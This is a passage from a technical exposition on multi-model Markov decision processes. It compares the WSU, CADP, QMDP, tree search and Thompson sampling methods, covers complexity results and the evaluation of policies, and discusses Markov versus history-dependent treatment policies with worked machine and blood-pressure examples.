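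Steimle and colleagues found that the loss from relying on the average model tends to be larger when the models differ more. The average model's policy can still be a useful starting point. Ahluwalia and colleagues suggest giving it to branch and bound as the first complete policy, so that the method can discard poor branches earlier.

Weight-Select-Update (WSU), a method by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, avoids the mistake about the two-step treatment by keeping a separate value for each model. It works backward from the last date and in each state chooses an action that maximizes

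Σₘ λₘ · qₜ(s, a, m).

WSU then calculates the chosen action's value in each model and moves to the previous date. For the treatment, it finds values of 0.81 and 0.01 and averages them only when it makes the decision. WSU evaluates its own policy correctly in every model. Its flaw is that it chooses actions using the prior weights λₘ at every date, as if reaching a state gave no evidence about the model.

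Suppose the owner of the machine has to run it fast in the first week. For the second week, WSU calculates a value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points for running the machine and 6 for overhauling it, whether or not the alarm has gone off. It therefore selects the policy of always running the machine, which has a weighted value of 7.

The correct comparison replaces the prior weights with the joint probabilities of state and model.

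| | Good order | Worn | Run | Overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Silent | 0.63 | 0.06 | 6.30 | 4.14 |

The first two columns give the probabilities, and the last two give what each action contributes to the weighted value. The owner should overhaul the machine after an alarm and run it otherwise, which earns 1.86 + 6.30 = 8.16. Both policies are Markov, and the second earns more only because its designer considered what an alarm implies.

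### Correcting the weights

Su and Petrik build this correction into a method called Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP). Coordinate ascent means improving one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed, and here each group is the rule for one date. CADP begins with any Markov policy π and calculates the joint probabilities forward in time:

b₁(s, m) = λₘ · μₘ(s),

bₜ₊₁(j, m) = Σₛ Σₐ pₘ(j | s, a) · πₜ(a | s) · bₜ(s, m).

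It then works backward from the last date. In each state it chooses

πₜ(s) = an action a that maximizes Σₘ bₜ(s, m) · qₜ(s, a, m),

and calculates the value of the new rule in each model, which it needs for the date before. The forward and backward steps together make one pass, and CADP repeats them until the weighted value stops rising. The only difference from WSU in the choice of action is that bₜ(s, m) replaces λₘ.

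Dividing bₜ(s, m) by its sum over the models gives the probability of model m given the policy, the date and the current state. The belief βₜ instead uses the whole path to that state. CADP computes all its probabilities before the run and produces an ordinary table of actions. Because b depends on the policy, CADP has to recalculate it whenever an earlier rule changes.

One pass takes O(T·S²·A·M) time. The method evaluates S·A state-action pairs at each of T dates in each of M models, and each evaluation sums over at most S next states. This is about as much work as solving each model once by backward induction. Su and Petrik give a running time of O(T²·S³·A²·M) for a plain coordinate ascent that recalculates everything after each small change.

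The weighted value never falls from one pass to the next. When the backward step reaches date t, the rules for earlier dates haven't changed yet, so the joint probabilities from the forward step are still correct. The rules for later dates have already been updated, and q is computed from the new ones. The chosen rule is therefore the best one for date t given all the others, and it can't be worse than the old rule, which was one of the candidates. So if CADP starts from WSU's policy, it ends with a policy at least as good. CADP must stop because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each further pass requires a strict improvement, although the number of passes could be exponential in the worst case.

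The sum Σₘ bₜ(s, m) · qₜ(s, a, m) is the derivative of the weighted value with respect to the probability of taking a in s at date t. Gradient methods also use this derivative, but they adjust all the probabilities a little at a time, while CADP moves all the probability to the best action at once.

### Where CADP can stop too early

CADP stops when no change at a single date improves the policy. Better policies may still exist, but reaching them requires changing the rules for two or more dates together. CADP can get stuck this way in the machine problem once the owner can choose the speed. The table gives the weighted values of four policies, all of which run the machine in week 2 if the alarm is silent.

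| | Run after an alarm | Overhaul after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow first week | 7.50 | 7.30 |
| Fast first week | 7.00 | 8.16 |

WSU chooses a slow week followed by running, which earns 7.50 points. CADP finds no improvement if it starts from that policy, because switching to a fast week helps only if the owner also starts overhauling after an alarm, and vice versa. A fast week wastes fuel while the owner ignores the alarm, and overhauling after an alarm is a mistake while the alarm is uninformative.

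The owner observes only the alarm, so a history-dependent policy can't earn more than 8.16 either. The 0.66 points lost here are therefore not due to the policy's lack of memory. On the 3-SAT problems, CADP changes one variable at a time, so it can stop at an assignment that no single change improves, even when another assignment satisfies every clause.

Starting CADP from several policies reduces the risk. If it starts from a fast week followed by always running, the backward step first changes the response to an alarm. A fast week is then the better choice, and CADP reaches 8.16 in one pass. Branch and bound proves that this is the best policy, which neither CADP's result nor the known-model value of 9.30 would do.

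### Newer methods

*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) presents a method that reduces the work between improvements. It looks for deterministic policies that use only the date and the current observation, which in a multi-model MDP is the visible state. Like CADP, it changes the rule for one date at a time using b and q. But it improves the policy in both directions, while CADP improves it only on the way back from the last date and uses the forward step just to update b.

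This works because changing the rule for date t affects b only at later dates and q only at earlier ones. If the next improvement is at date t + 1, the method updates b only for that date. If it is at date t − 1, the method updates only one set of q values. van Zuijlen and Antunes prove that moving one date at a time minimizes the evaluation work per improvement among schedules that repeat and cover every date. Their proof assumes that updates take the same work at every date and that all improvements are equally valuable. Compared with sweeping only backward, the reduction in work approaches one half when there are many dates.

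Another version estimates the necessary quantities from data when the probabilities are unknown but the decision maker can collect trial runs. One variant needs the hidden part of the state in the training data, which is realistic in a simulator. The other uses observations alone but requires new data after every improvement.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a practical algorithm for the worst-case objective when the set of models is finite and part of the ordinary state is also hidden.

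The two-way method also improves the policy steadily and may stop at a local optimum. Updating the weeks in a different order can lead to a different local optimum. In the machine problem, suppose both methods start from a fast week followed by always running. CADP changes the second week first and reaches 8.16. The two-way method begins with a forward sweep, so it changes the first week to slow and stops at 7.50.

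## Computing a history-dependent policy

In a problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 15 periods, a Markov policy is a table with 4 × 15 = 60 entries. A history-dependent policy needs far more entries. By the last decision, the system has passed through 15 states and the decision maker has taken 14 actions, so there are 4¹⁵ × 3¹⁴ possible histories, or about 5 × 10¹⁵. Under a deterministic policy, the states determine the actions, so there is only one history for each sequence of states, but that still leaves 4¹⁵ histories, or about 10⁹, for the last decision alone. Adding one more period adds 4 entries to the Markov table but multiplies the number of histories under a deterministic policy by 4.

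Many of these histories may lead to the same belief and therefore to the same action. In the earlier example with actions A and B, each attempt has two possible actions and two possible results, so 4¹⁴ histories, or about 268 million, can precede a fifteenth attempt. The belief depends only on how many of the 14 results favor model 1, so it can take only 15 values. The number of beliefs stays this small only when different pieces of evidence have the same strength. If every transition has its own pair of probabilities, most differences between histories change the belief.

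### Why the problem is PSPACE-hard

Le Tallec proved that finding the best history-dependent policy for a multi-model MDP is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger.

The proof replaces 3-SAT with formulas in which some variables are introduced by "for every" and others by "there is". For example, "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true because y can be the opposite of x. It would be false if the order were "there is a y such that for every x".

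As in the 3-SAT proof, each clause becomes a model, and the system moves to the state "satisfied" as soon as some variable makes the clause true. The decision maker still chooses the value of each "there is" variable, but a fair coin toss sets the value of each "for every" variable, and the next state shows the result. A run earns 1 point if it reaches "satisfied". Some policy has a weighted value of 1 exactly when the formula is true, because such a policy must satisfy every clause after every sequence of tosses.

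In the example, if the coin makes x true, the first clause is satisfied, so a run that still reaches variable y must belong to the second clause, and y should be false. If x is false, y should be true by the same reasoning. A decision maker who remembers x always earns the point. The state at variable y doesn't include the value of x, so a Markov policy has to give the same answer in both cases, and it earns only 0.75 with equal weights. In a longer formula, the right choice may depend on all the earlier tosses, and 20 tosses have about a million possible results.

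Finding the best Markov policy is also hard, but a proposed one is easy to check by evaluating its table in each model and adding up the results. A history-dependent policy may be too long to write down, so there may be no short proof that some policy reaches a given value. Unless NP equals PSPACE, there is also no general way to turn the history-dependent problem into a mixed-integer program of manageable size, as there was for Markov policies.

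Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the corresponding result for POMDPs. They also drew the stronger conclusion that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, an optimal POMDP policy most likely cannot be carried out with modest time and memory at each decision.

Approximation is also hard in general. Using history doesn't increase the value in the 3-SAT problems, so Håstad's limit of 7/8 also applies to the history value. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* shows that approximation can even be PSPACE-hard, but the proof requires the allowed error to shrink exponentially as the formula gets longer.

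### One backward step by hand

Backward induction over beliefs has to cover infinitely many beliefs, but a finite list of plans is enough. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe these plans as policy trees. A policy tree specifies an action for now and, for each observation that may follow, another tree for the remaining periods. In a multi-model MDP the observation is the next state, and each tree has one expected value in each model. With two models, a tree worth v₁ in model 1 and v₂ in model 2 has the value

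β · v₁ + (1 − β) · v₂,

where β is the probability of model 1. This is a straight line in β. The decision maker can pick the best tree for the current belief, so the value function is the upper edge of all the lines. That is why it is piecewise linear and convex.

The example of the uncertain blood pressure treatment is small enough to solve by hand. Treatment brings high pressure down with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2. Waiting does so with probability 0.2 in both. At the last visit, the two possible plans for a patient with high pressure are to treat, which is worth 5 points in model 1 and 1 in model 2, and to wait, which is worth 2 in both. If pressure is normal, the best plan is still to wait, which is worth 8.5 in both models.

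We then work backward to the first visit, for a patient with high pressure. The doctor can treat or wait, and can combine either choice with either of the plans for a patient whose pressure is still high a year later. For example, treating at both visits is worth −1 + 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.1 in model 1 and −1 + 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.5 in model 2.

| First visit | Second visit, if still high | Model 1 | Model 2 | Best when β is |
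|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Treat | 6.1 | 1.5 | above 0.71 |
| Treat | Wait | 4.9 | 2.3 | never |
| Wait | Treat | 5.7 | 2.5 | between 0.25 and 0.71 |
| Wait | Wait | 3.3 | 3.3 | below 0.25 |

Under the plan "treat, then wait", the doctor uses the first treatment as a test and waits if it fails. This plan is worse than "wait, then treat" in both models, so the doctor can discard it whatever her belief about the models. The other three plans form the value function. At the earlier weight of 1/3 for model 1, the best plan is to wait and then treat if pressure is still high, which is worth about 3.57 points.

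A plan can also be useless even if no single alternative beats it in both models. Suppose another plan were worth 4.2 in model 1 and 2.7 in model 2. It would beat "wait, wait" in model 1 and "wait, then treat" in model 2. But at β = 0.25, where those two plans are both worth 3.3, it would be worth only about 3.08, and at least one of them would also beat it at every other belief.

### How the number of plans grows

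In general, the backward step for state s combines each action a with one plan for every possible next state j. The value of the combination in model m is

rₘ(s, a) + Σⱼ pₘ(j | s, a) · vₘ(j),

where vₘ(j) is the value in model m of the plan chosen for j. If each of S next states has K plans, A actions give A · K^S combinations. The exponent is S because the decision maker may choose a different plan for each next state. With 4 states and 3 actions, the numbers for each state are as follows.

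| Decisions left | Plans if none are discarded | Most that can be useful with two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 243 | 27 |
| 3 | about 10¹⁰ | 315 |
| 4 | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ | 3,771 |

The last column is much smaller because the belief is a single number. For a given action, the best plans for one next state form a line with at most K − 1 bends. Adding the lines for S next states gives at most S(K − 1) bends, so there are at most S(K − 1) + 1 straight pieces. With A actions, at most A · [S(K − 1) + 1] plans can be useful. To benefit from this, a solver should combine the plans for two next states and discard the useless combinations before adding a third state. The limit still grows about twelvefold with each extra period, and it does not hold for three or more models.

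With more than two models, a solver can use a linear program to test whether to keep a plan. The program finds the belief at which the plan has the largest advantage over the best other plan, and the solver discards the plan if that advantage is not positive. Because the decision maker sees the state, the program needs only one probability for each model, and the solver keeps a separate list of plans for each state.

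Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm avoids generating all the combinations. For each action, it starts a list with a plan that is best at some belief. It then searches for a belief, called a witness, at which changing what a listed plan does after one observation would help, and adds the best plan for that belief to the list. When no witness remains, the list for that action is complete. The running time depends on how long these lists are. They can be exponentially longer than the final list of useful plans, though Kaelbling and colleagues say this seems rare in practice.

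Backward induction also computes plans for beliefs that may never occur. Hauskrecht (2000) points out in *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* that when the starting belief is known, it is often easier to list the histories that can follow and solve the resulting decision tree. The tree grows exponentially with the number of periods, but the number of plans in backward induction can grow faster. Hauskrecht suggests using backward induction for the last few periods and a tree for the earlier ones, so that neither the tree nor the set of plans grows as large as it would if one method covered every period.

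### QMDP and the value of information

When exact planning is too slow, one of the simplest approximations is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. In a multi-model MDP, it first solves each model separately. Let q*ₜ(s, a, m) be the value of taking action a and then following the best policy for model m. At each decision, QMDP takes an action that maximizes

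Σₘ β(m) · q*ₜ(s, a, m).

This policy is history-dependent because the belief changes as evidence arrives. But the value of each action is calculated as if the decision maker will learn the true model immediately afterwards, so it doesn't include the value of the information the action provides.

In Su and Petrik's example, the safe action earns 2 points and the risky one earns 0 or 3. With equal weights and n visits left, QMDP assigns a value of 2 + 2.5(n − 1) to the safe action and 1.5 + 2.5(n − 1) to the risky one. It therefore chooses the safe action, which reveals nothing about the model, so it makes the same choice at every visit. Over 10 visits it earns 20 points, the same as the best Markov policy, whereas exploring first earns 24.

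QMDP can do even worse than a Markov policy when it waits for information that never comes. Suppose two models are equally likely and the decision maker can bet on either, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. A bet ends the run. Postponing it by one period loses 0.1 points and reveals nothing. QMDP values a bet at 0 and a postponement at −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so it postpones until the last period. On average, it loses 0.9 points over 10 periods, while betting immediately loses nothing.

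Sutton and Barto say in *Reinforcement Learning* that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information but can work surprisingly well. Hauskrecht notes that it may still choose an informative action in some problems. In Su and Petrik's example, it chooses the risky action if model 1 has a weight of 0.1, because that action is then better even for a single visit.

QMDP overestimates its own performance, but its estimate is useful as an upper bound. Hauskrecht proves that the estimate is never below the best attainable value and never above the known-model value. For 10 visits in the example it is 24.5, between the history value of 24 and the known-model value of 25. Hauskrecht also proposes a "fast informed bound", which can be tighter in a general POMDP because it partly accounts for what the decision maker will observe. It is no tighter here, because nothing else is hidden once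 the model and the next visible state are fixed, so its formula reduces to QMDP's.

### Tree search and its simulation budget

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) applies it to POMDPs. In a multi-model MDP, each simulation works as follows:

1. Draw a model from the current belief and keep it for the whole simulation.
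2. Choose actions within a tree of histories, favoring those with high average returns but adding a bonus for those that the search has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a history outside the tree, add it and finish the run with a simple policy, such as choosing at random.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

After a fixed number of simulations, the decision maker takes the action with the highest average, observes the real next state, updates the belief and searches again.

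The search doesn't have to calculate beliefs inside the tree. Suppose half the simulations use model 1, in which A succeeds with probability 0.7, and half use model 2, in which it succeeds with probability 0.3. Of the simulations in which A succeeds, about 70% will be using model 1, and 0.7 is the correct probability for model 1 after a success.

Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), a related method, uses the same device, called root sampling, when the possible models form a continuous range. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez et al., 2012) found that updating the belief throughout the tree took too much computation for most priors. BAMCP instead draws a model only at the start of each simulation, and generates the model's unknown probabilities only when the simulation needs them. It also learns a policy for choosing actions in the rest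 of each simulation, instead of choosing them at random. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains that BAMCP converges to the optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many simulations.

With a limited budget, the search may miss benefits that arrive late. With 3 actions and 4 next states, each period has 12 possible continuations. If 10,000 simulations are spread evenly over them, each history three periods ahead gets about six visits, and most histories four periods ahead get none. The search concentrates on promising actions, but exploration often looks unpromising at first. In Su and Petrik's example with equal weights, random play after the tree ends earns the same on average whether or not an earlier action has revealed the model, so the risky action looks better than the safe one only if the tree reaches the third visit to state 1.

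Random variation also makes a small gain hard to detect. In the two-year drug trial, starting with the new drug earns 1.05 points on average and using the old drug earns 1. Even if every simulation uses the right choice in the second year, each first action needs about 1,760 simulations for the difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. If the gain were half as large, each would need about four times as many.

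### Thompson sampling and long runs

Thompson sampling needs much less planning because it only requires the best policy for each model. The version described earlier draws a new model at each visit. Su and Petrik also adapt a version for repeated episodes. It draws one model at the start of each episode, follows that model's best policy to the end, and uses the updated belief to draw the next model. As written, their algorithm updates the belief from rewards alone, so it ignores any further evidence in the transitions.

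If there is only one episode, this version never uses what it learns. Its weighted value is then an average of the weighted values of the models' own best policies, which can all be Markov, so it can't exceed the Markov value. For the women in the heart disease study, it would follow the ACC/AHA and Framingham plans half the time each and gain about 780 QALYs per 1,000 patients, compared with 806 for the compromise plan, which is a fixed Markov policy. Thompson sampling becomes useful if the same unknown model applies over many episodes, because the loss from early mistakes is then spread over all of them.

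The next table compares the methods over 10 visits in Su and Petrik's example, with equal weights.

| Method | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Model known from the start | 25 |
| Best history-dependent policy | 24 |
| Tree search with unlimited simulations | 24 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at each visit | 23.5 |
| Best Markov policy | 20 |
| QMDP | 20 |
| Tree search that covers only the current visit, then random play | 20 |
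| Thompson sampling, one draw for the whole run | 17.5 |

QMDP, the shallow tree search and Thompson sampling with a single draw all use a belief, but none of them outperforms the best Markov policy. Using a belief is therefore not enough to gain from history.

### Problems with only a few models

The PSPACE-hardness proof needs many models, so a good approximation may still be feasible to compute when there are only two or three. With two models, backward induction can compute values on a grid of beliefs and interpolate linearly between them. Hauskrecht surveys such grid methods for POMDPs.

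Suppose rewards are never negative and no policy can earn more than R in total. The value function is then convex, with a slope between −R and R. With N equal intervals, a straight line between neighboring grid points overestimates it by at most R/(2N). Over T periods, the errors add up to at most T · R/(2N). For 15 periods, 750 intervals are enough to estimate the history value to within 1% of R. With 4 states, there are about 45,000 combinations of state, date and belief, which is a small calculation.

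A grid for M models needs roughly N^(M−1) points, so the method soon becomes impractical as models are added. An error of 1% can also be too large. In the heart disease problem, 1% of 20 years is 73 days, which is more than the 48-day upper limit on the gain for each woman.

Exact planning is easy with a few models if all transitions are deterministic and every run starts in the same state. Observations can then rule models out, but they don't change the relative weights of the models that remain. With M models there are at most 2^M − 1 possible beliefs, one for each set of models that could remain. Ten models give at most 1,023 beliefs, so the problem with 4 states and 15 periods has at most 61,380 combinations to evaluate. With 40 models there could be about 10¹² beliefs, and exact planning is NP-hard if the number of models can grow.

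Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study such special cases for the worst-case objective, allowing part of the ordinary state to be hidden as well. They find that three become no harder than NP:

- **Deterministic transitions and observations.** An optimal deterministic policy for any given weights has a short description.
- **No observations.** A deterministic policy is just a sequence of actions.
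- **An equal chance of seeing the state.** The models have the same transitions and rewards, and differ only in the probability that the decision maker sees the true state, which is the same in every state. Seeing it more often never hurts, so it is enough to solve the model with the lowest probability.

In the first two cases, drawing one of several models at random produces another problem of the same type, so the policies stay short. The decision maker can then achieve the best guarantee by choosing a deterministic policy at random once, at the start, from a set with no more policies than there are models. The learner in the hub example mixes two policies in this way, tossing a coin at the first visit and then adapting.

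A Markov policy cannot depend on an initial random draw, so it has to randomize separately at each date. Bovy, Probine and colleagues prove that finding the best Markov policy for the worst case is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose complexity lies between NP and PSPACE. A history-dependent policy can therefore be easier to find than a Markov one when transitions are deterministic and the objective is worst-case, unless the two classes of problem turn out to be equally hard.

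Other simple-looking cases remain PSPACE-complete. In one, the models have identical transitions and rewards, and the decision maker always sees a unique label for the current state, but the same label can refer to different states in different models. In another, the chance of seeing the state varies from state to state and from model to model.

For general problems with a finite set of models, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* gives a new exact algorithm for the worst case. Like the calculation for the blood pressure patient, it works backward, lists each plan's value in each model, and discards any plan that another matches or beats in every model. The decision maker can find the best mixture from the final list. The algorithm is generally faster than the previous exact method and solved a problem with 574 states, but the longest horizon it solved was 7 periods.

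## Checking, explaining and deploying a policy

Steimle focuses on deterministic Markov policies because they have the same form as the best policy for a single model, need only the current state, and translate easily into treatment guidelines. Wu and colleagues also say deterministic policies are often easier to implement, verify and communicate. How much these advantages matter depends on the size of the problem and on what the candidate models disagree about.

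### Evaluating a policy in known models

An analyst can evaluate a Markov policy with just one backward pass per model, using the policy's actions instead of searching for the best ones. With 4 states, 15 periods and two models, the two passes compute 120 numbers, and the analyst can also read all 60 entries of the policy.

The same method works for a history-dependent policy if the history replaces the state, but in a problem of this size, about a billion histories can precede the last decision. Exact evaluation is therefore practical only if the policy uses a short summary of the history. In the example with actions A and B, the belief has only 15 possible values before the fifteenth attempt, so the analyst can add it to the state and evaluate the policy as before.

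Otherwise, the analyst can simulate the policy many times in each model and average the results. If the total reward is always between 0 and 1, 10,000 runs give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many histories are possible. The test takes longer if each decision needs a lot of computation. If a tree search uses 10,000 simulations per decision, 10,000 test runs of 15 periods require 1.5 billion simulations.

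Simulation can also miss rare mistakes. If a programming error affects one run in 100,000, 10,000 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time. But someone who checks all 60 entries of a Markov table can find every wrong one. This advantage shrinks as the table grows. The heart disease policy has more than 80,000 entries, which is more than any doctor will read.

A Markov policy's worst-case value can also be hard to compute. With a finite list of models, the analyst evaluates the policy in each and takes the lowest value. But Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Mannor, Mebel and Xu that computing the worst-case value is NP-hard when only a limited number of transition probabilities can depart from their nominal values. The proof covers both Markov and history-dependent policies.

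### Evaluating a policy from past records

A hospital may want to know how well a new treatment rule would work before using it, but have data only from patients treated under an old one. Estimating one policy's value from data gathered under another is called off-policy evaluation.

One method, importance sampling, weights each record by the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old one would have. It works for any policy but can require an enormous number of records. Suppose the old policy chose one of two drugs at random at each of 20 visits, and the new policy is deterministic. Only about one record in a million matches the new policy at every visit, and all the others have a weight of zero.

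If the new policy is Markov and the system is an ordinary MDP, the evaluator can combine parts of different records, such as one patient's outcome after a treatment at 60 and another's after a treatment at 61. The records only need to contain enough examples of each state and action that the new policy would produce.

Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* that this shortcut can fail for history-dependent policies. Their result concerns model-free methods, which look up the new policy's action probabilities only for histories that appear in the records. In a version of their example, each of 21 decisions is a choice between L and R. Only the last decision affects the reward, which is 1 point for L and 0 for R. Two policies choose L for the first 20 decisions, then the first policy chooses L again and the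 second chooses R. After any history that contains an R, the two policies behave identically.

The first policy is worth 1 point and the second is worth 0. If the old policy chose at random, only about one record in a million begins with 20 L's, so 10,000 records have about a 1% chance of including one. Without such a record, a model-free method has the same information about both policies and cannot rank them. A Markov policy would avoid this problem because every record reaches the state where the policy makes its last choice.

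The system in this example is fully observable and fully known, so an evaluator who runs the two policies in a model of it gets the correct values immediately. The result therefore supports using a model for evaluation, but does not by itself justify avoiding history-dependent policies.

Zhang and Jiang go on to analyse a model-based method for POMDPs. The evaluator starts with a set of candidate descriptions of the whole system, discards those in which observations give too little evidence about the hidden state, picks the one that makes the records most likely, and runs the new policy in it. Their guarantees rest on four assumptions:

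- The old policy used only information in the records, and it gave every action at least some minimum probability after every history.
- One of the candidate descriptions is correct.
- The histories in the records lead to sufficiently varied beliefs about the hidden state.
- Observations give evidence about the hidden state. In the stronger version of this assumption, the current observation is enough. In the weaker version, the evaluator may also need later actions and observations.

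The table shows when it is enough for the number of records to grow polynomially with the horizon and with measures of how well the assumptions hold.

| Old policy | New policy | Model-free | Model-based, current observation is enough | Model-based, later observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Markov | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Markov | History-dependent | No | Yes | Yes |
| History-dependent | History-dependent | No | Yes | Unknown |

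Data from a Markov policy can therefore be enough to evaluate a history-dependent one. In the cases marked "Yes" for a history-dependent policy, the error bound is proportional to T²/√n, where T is the horizon and n is the number of records. If everything else stays the same, doubling the horizon requires 16 times as many records to keep the same bound. Zhang and Jiang conjecture that the unknown case is intractable.

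For a multi-model MDP, the relevant column depends on whether all patients share the same true model. If they do, the records come from one ordinary MDP and the current observation is the whole state. The model-based method works in this case, even if the doctors who produced the records considered each patient's history. If the true model varies from patient to patient, the evaluator can't distinguish the models using the visible state alone and needs later observations. The guarantee then requires the old policy to have been Markov. Doctors who read charts don't follow a Markov policy, so their records fall into the unknown case.

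### Guidelines, records and memory

Steimle argues that deterministic Markov policies are ideal for medicine because doctors can follow them using what they know at the visit, such as the patient's current blood pressure. She also cites a Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network report that compared breast cancer models. The report concludes that results from several models should be almost as simple for policymakers to use as results from one. A Markov policy meets this requirement because a clinic that already uses a table based on one model only has to replace the entries.

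But clinics do keep records, and Steimle's policy depends on one, the list of drugs a patient already takes. A policy with more than 80,000 entries needs software to look up the right one, and that software could also update a belief.

With two models, the belief is a single number, which a nurse could keep by hand as a running score. In the example of the uncertain blood pressure treatment, let the score be the base-2 logarithm of the odds of model 1 against model 2. The odds start at 1 to 2, so the score starts at −1. If pressure stays high, the odds halve and the score falls by 1 after treatment, but neither changes without treatment. At the last visit, the doctor should treat high pressure if the score is above about −1.6, or a probability of 0.25 for model 1. The doctor therefore waits with the patient whose treatment failed, whose score is −2, and treats the untreated patient, whose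 score is still −1.

Mistakes in the records matter more when a policy uses a belief. Suppose a clerk forgets to enter the first patient's treatment. The score stays at −1, and the doctor gives a second treatment that the correct score would have ruled out. If there were more visits, the score would be 1 point too high at each one. Under a Markov policy, a mistaken reading directly affects only the decision based on it. If a patient arrives without a chart, the doctor can start from the model weights, but loses any earlier evidence.

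Simple controllers may have very little memory. With three actions, each table entry takes 2 bits, so a Markov policy for 4 states and 15 periods fits in 15 bytes. A table that also covers 751 values of the belief takes about 11 kilobytes, and one with 101 values takes about 1.5 kilobytes. To update the score, the controller must also store one number for each combination of state, action and next state, or 48 numbers if the transition probabilities don't change with the date. A table with an entry for every sequence of states before the last decision would take about 270 megabytes. A small device may therefore have room for a belief over two models even if it can't store a full table of histories.

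### Objections to randomizing

Steimle thinks randomized treatment is unlikely to be considered ethical outside clinical trials. Grand-Clément writes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomizing delegates part of the decision to a random number generator. Wu and colleagues give examples from engineering. Pedestrians and other drivers may find a randomized self-driving car hard to predict, and safety certification may require the car to behave the same way under the same conditions. Engineers also have trouble debugging an industrial process if they can't reproduce what it did.

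None of these objections rules out using history. A decision maker can always attain the history value without randomizing, and in the hub example, even a deterministic policy that learns has a higher guarantee than any Markov policy.

A deterministic history-dependent policy can still look inconsistent to someone who sees only the current state. Two patients with the same blood pressure may receive different treatments. Their doctor can explain the difference by pointing to their charts, and an engineer can reproduce a controller's decision by replaying its stored history. If the controller uses tree search, the engineer also needs the random numbers the search used.

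### Whether learning suits medical decisions

Steimle considers Bayesian updating unsuitable for her short-horizon medical problems, but accepts that learning suits areas such as mobile health, where a system may collect many more observations.

Another reason is that her heart disease model uses the same probabilities for changes in blood pressure and cholesterol under both risk sources, so a new reading is no evidence about which source is right. The sources give different probabilities of a stroke or coronary event, but the only evidence this provides is the years without an event, and that evidence is weak.

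This reason does not apply to all of medicine. In the blood pressure example, the models differed on how well a drug lowers blood pressure, and one failed treatment was enough to change the next decision. Other problems require a belief even when the model is known. *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Denton, 2023) considers several credible models for the active surveillance of prostate cancer, in which doctors monitor a cancer instead of treating it immediately. Part of the patient's state is hidden, so past test results can be useful whichever model is true.

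Doctors can also learn from many patients at once. Suppose, as before, that one source puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 2%, and that the same source is right for everyone. If 1,000 patients have 10 events in a year, the probability that the first source is right rises from 0.5 to about 0.96. Guideline developers could then recalculate the guideline with the new weights. Each patient would still be treated under a Markov policy, and the learning would happen between editions of the guideline.

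### When none of the models is true

A belief gives only the relative plausibility of the candidate models. Even if none of them is true, the belief can approach certainty in one, usually the one that best predicts the observations. That model may be badly wrong about the effects of the actions.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient every month and chooses between two preventive drugs. The state is the latest reading, high or low, and neither drug affects future readings. In model 1, with invented numbers throughout, readings are high with probability 0.7 and drug A is worth 0.8 points a month. In model 2, readings are high with probability 0.3 and drug A is worth 0.2. Drug B is worth 0.55 in both. The models are equally likely, and the doctor never directly observes a drug's benefit.

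In reality, readings are high with probability 0.6, but drug A is worth only 0.2. Each high reading multiplies the odds of model 1 by 7/3, and each low reading divides them by the same number. After 30 high readings and 20 low ones, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The doctor is then more than 99.9% sure of model 1 and wrongly prescribes drug A.

The best Markov policy is also vulnerable, because the current reading is evidence about which model is correct. A single high reading raises the probability of model 1 to 0.7, which makes drug A look worth 0.62 points, compared with 0.38 after a low reading. The policy therefore prescribes A after a high reading and B after a low one. The table gives the expected points per month.

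| Policy | Model 1 is true | Model 2 is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best Markov policy | 0.725 | 0.445 | 0.34 |
| Belief-based policy, after many readings | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The belief-based policy performs at least as well as the other policies if one of the two models is true, but performs worst if neither is. The Markov policy makes the same mistake, but only in the 60% of months with a high reading, and further data can't make it more confident.

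Poor weights can expose a Markov policy to the full error from the start. If model 1 has a weight of 0.8, the best Markov policy prescribes A whatever the reading. It earns 0.2 points a month, both in the real system and if model 2 is true, and cannot recover. A doctor who updates a belief from the same weights would switch to B once low readings outnumbered high ones by two. Updating can correct bad weights, but not a set of models that are all wrong.

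Checking whether the favoured model fits the data can help, but belief in that model may become strong long before the check detects a problem. In 50 readings, model 1 predicts about 35 high ones, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 30 would not be surprising. In 500 readings, 300 high ones would be nearly five standard deviations below the prediction. Even then, the readings would provide no direct evidence about the value of drug A, so the doctor would need separate data on the drug's effects.

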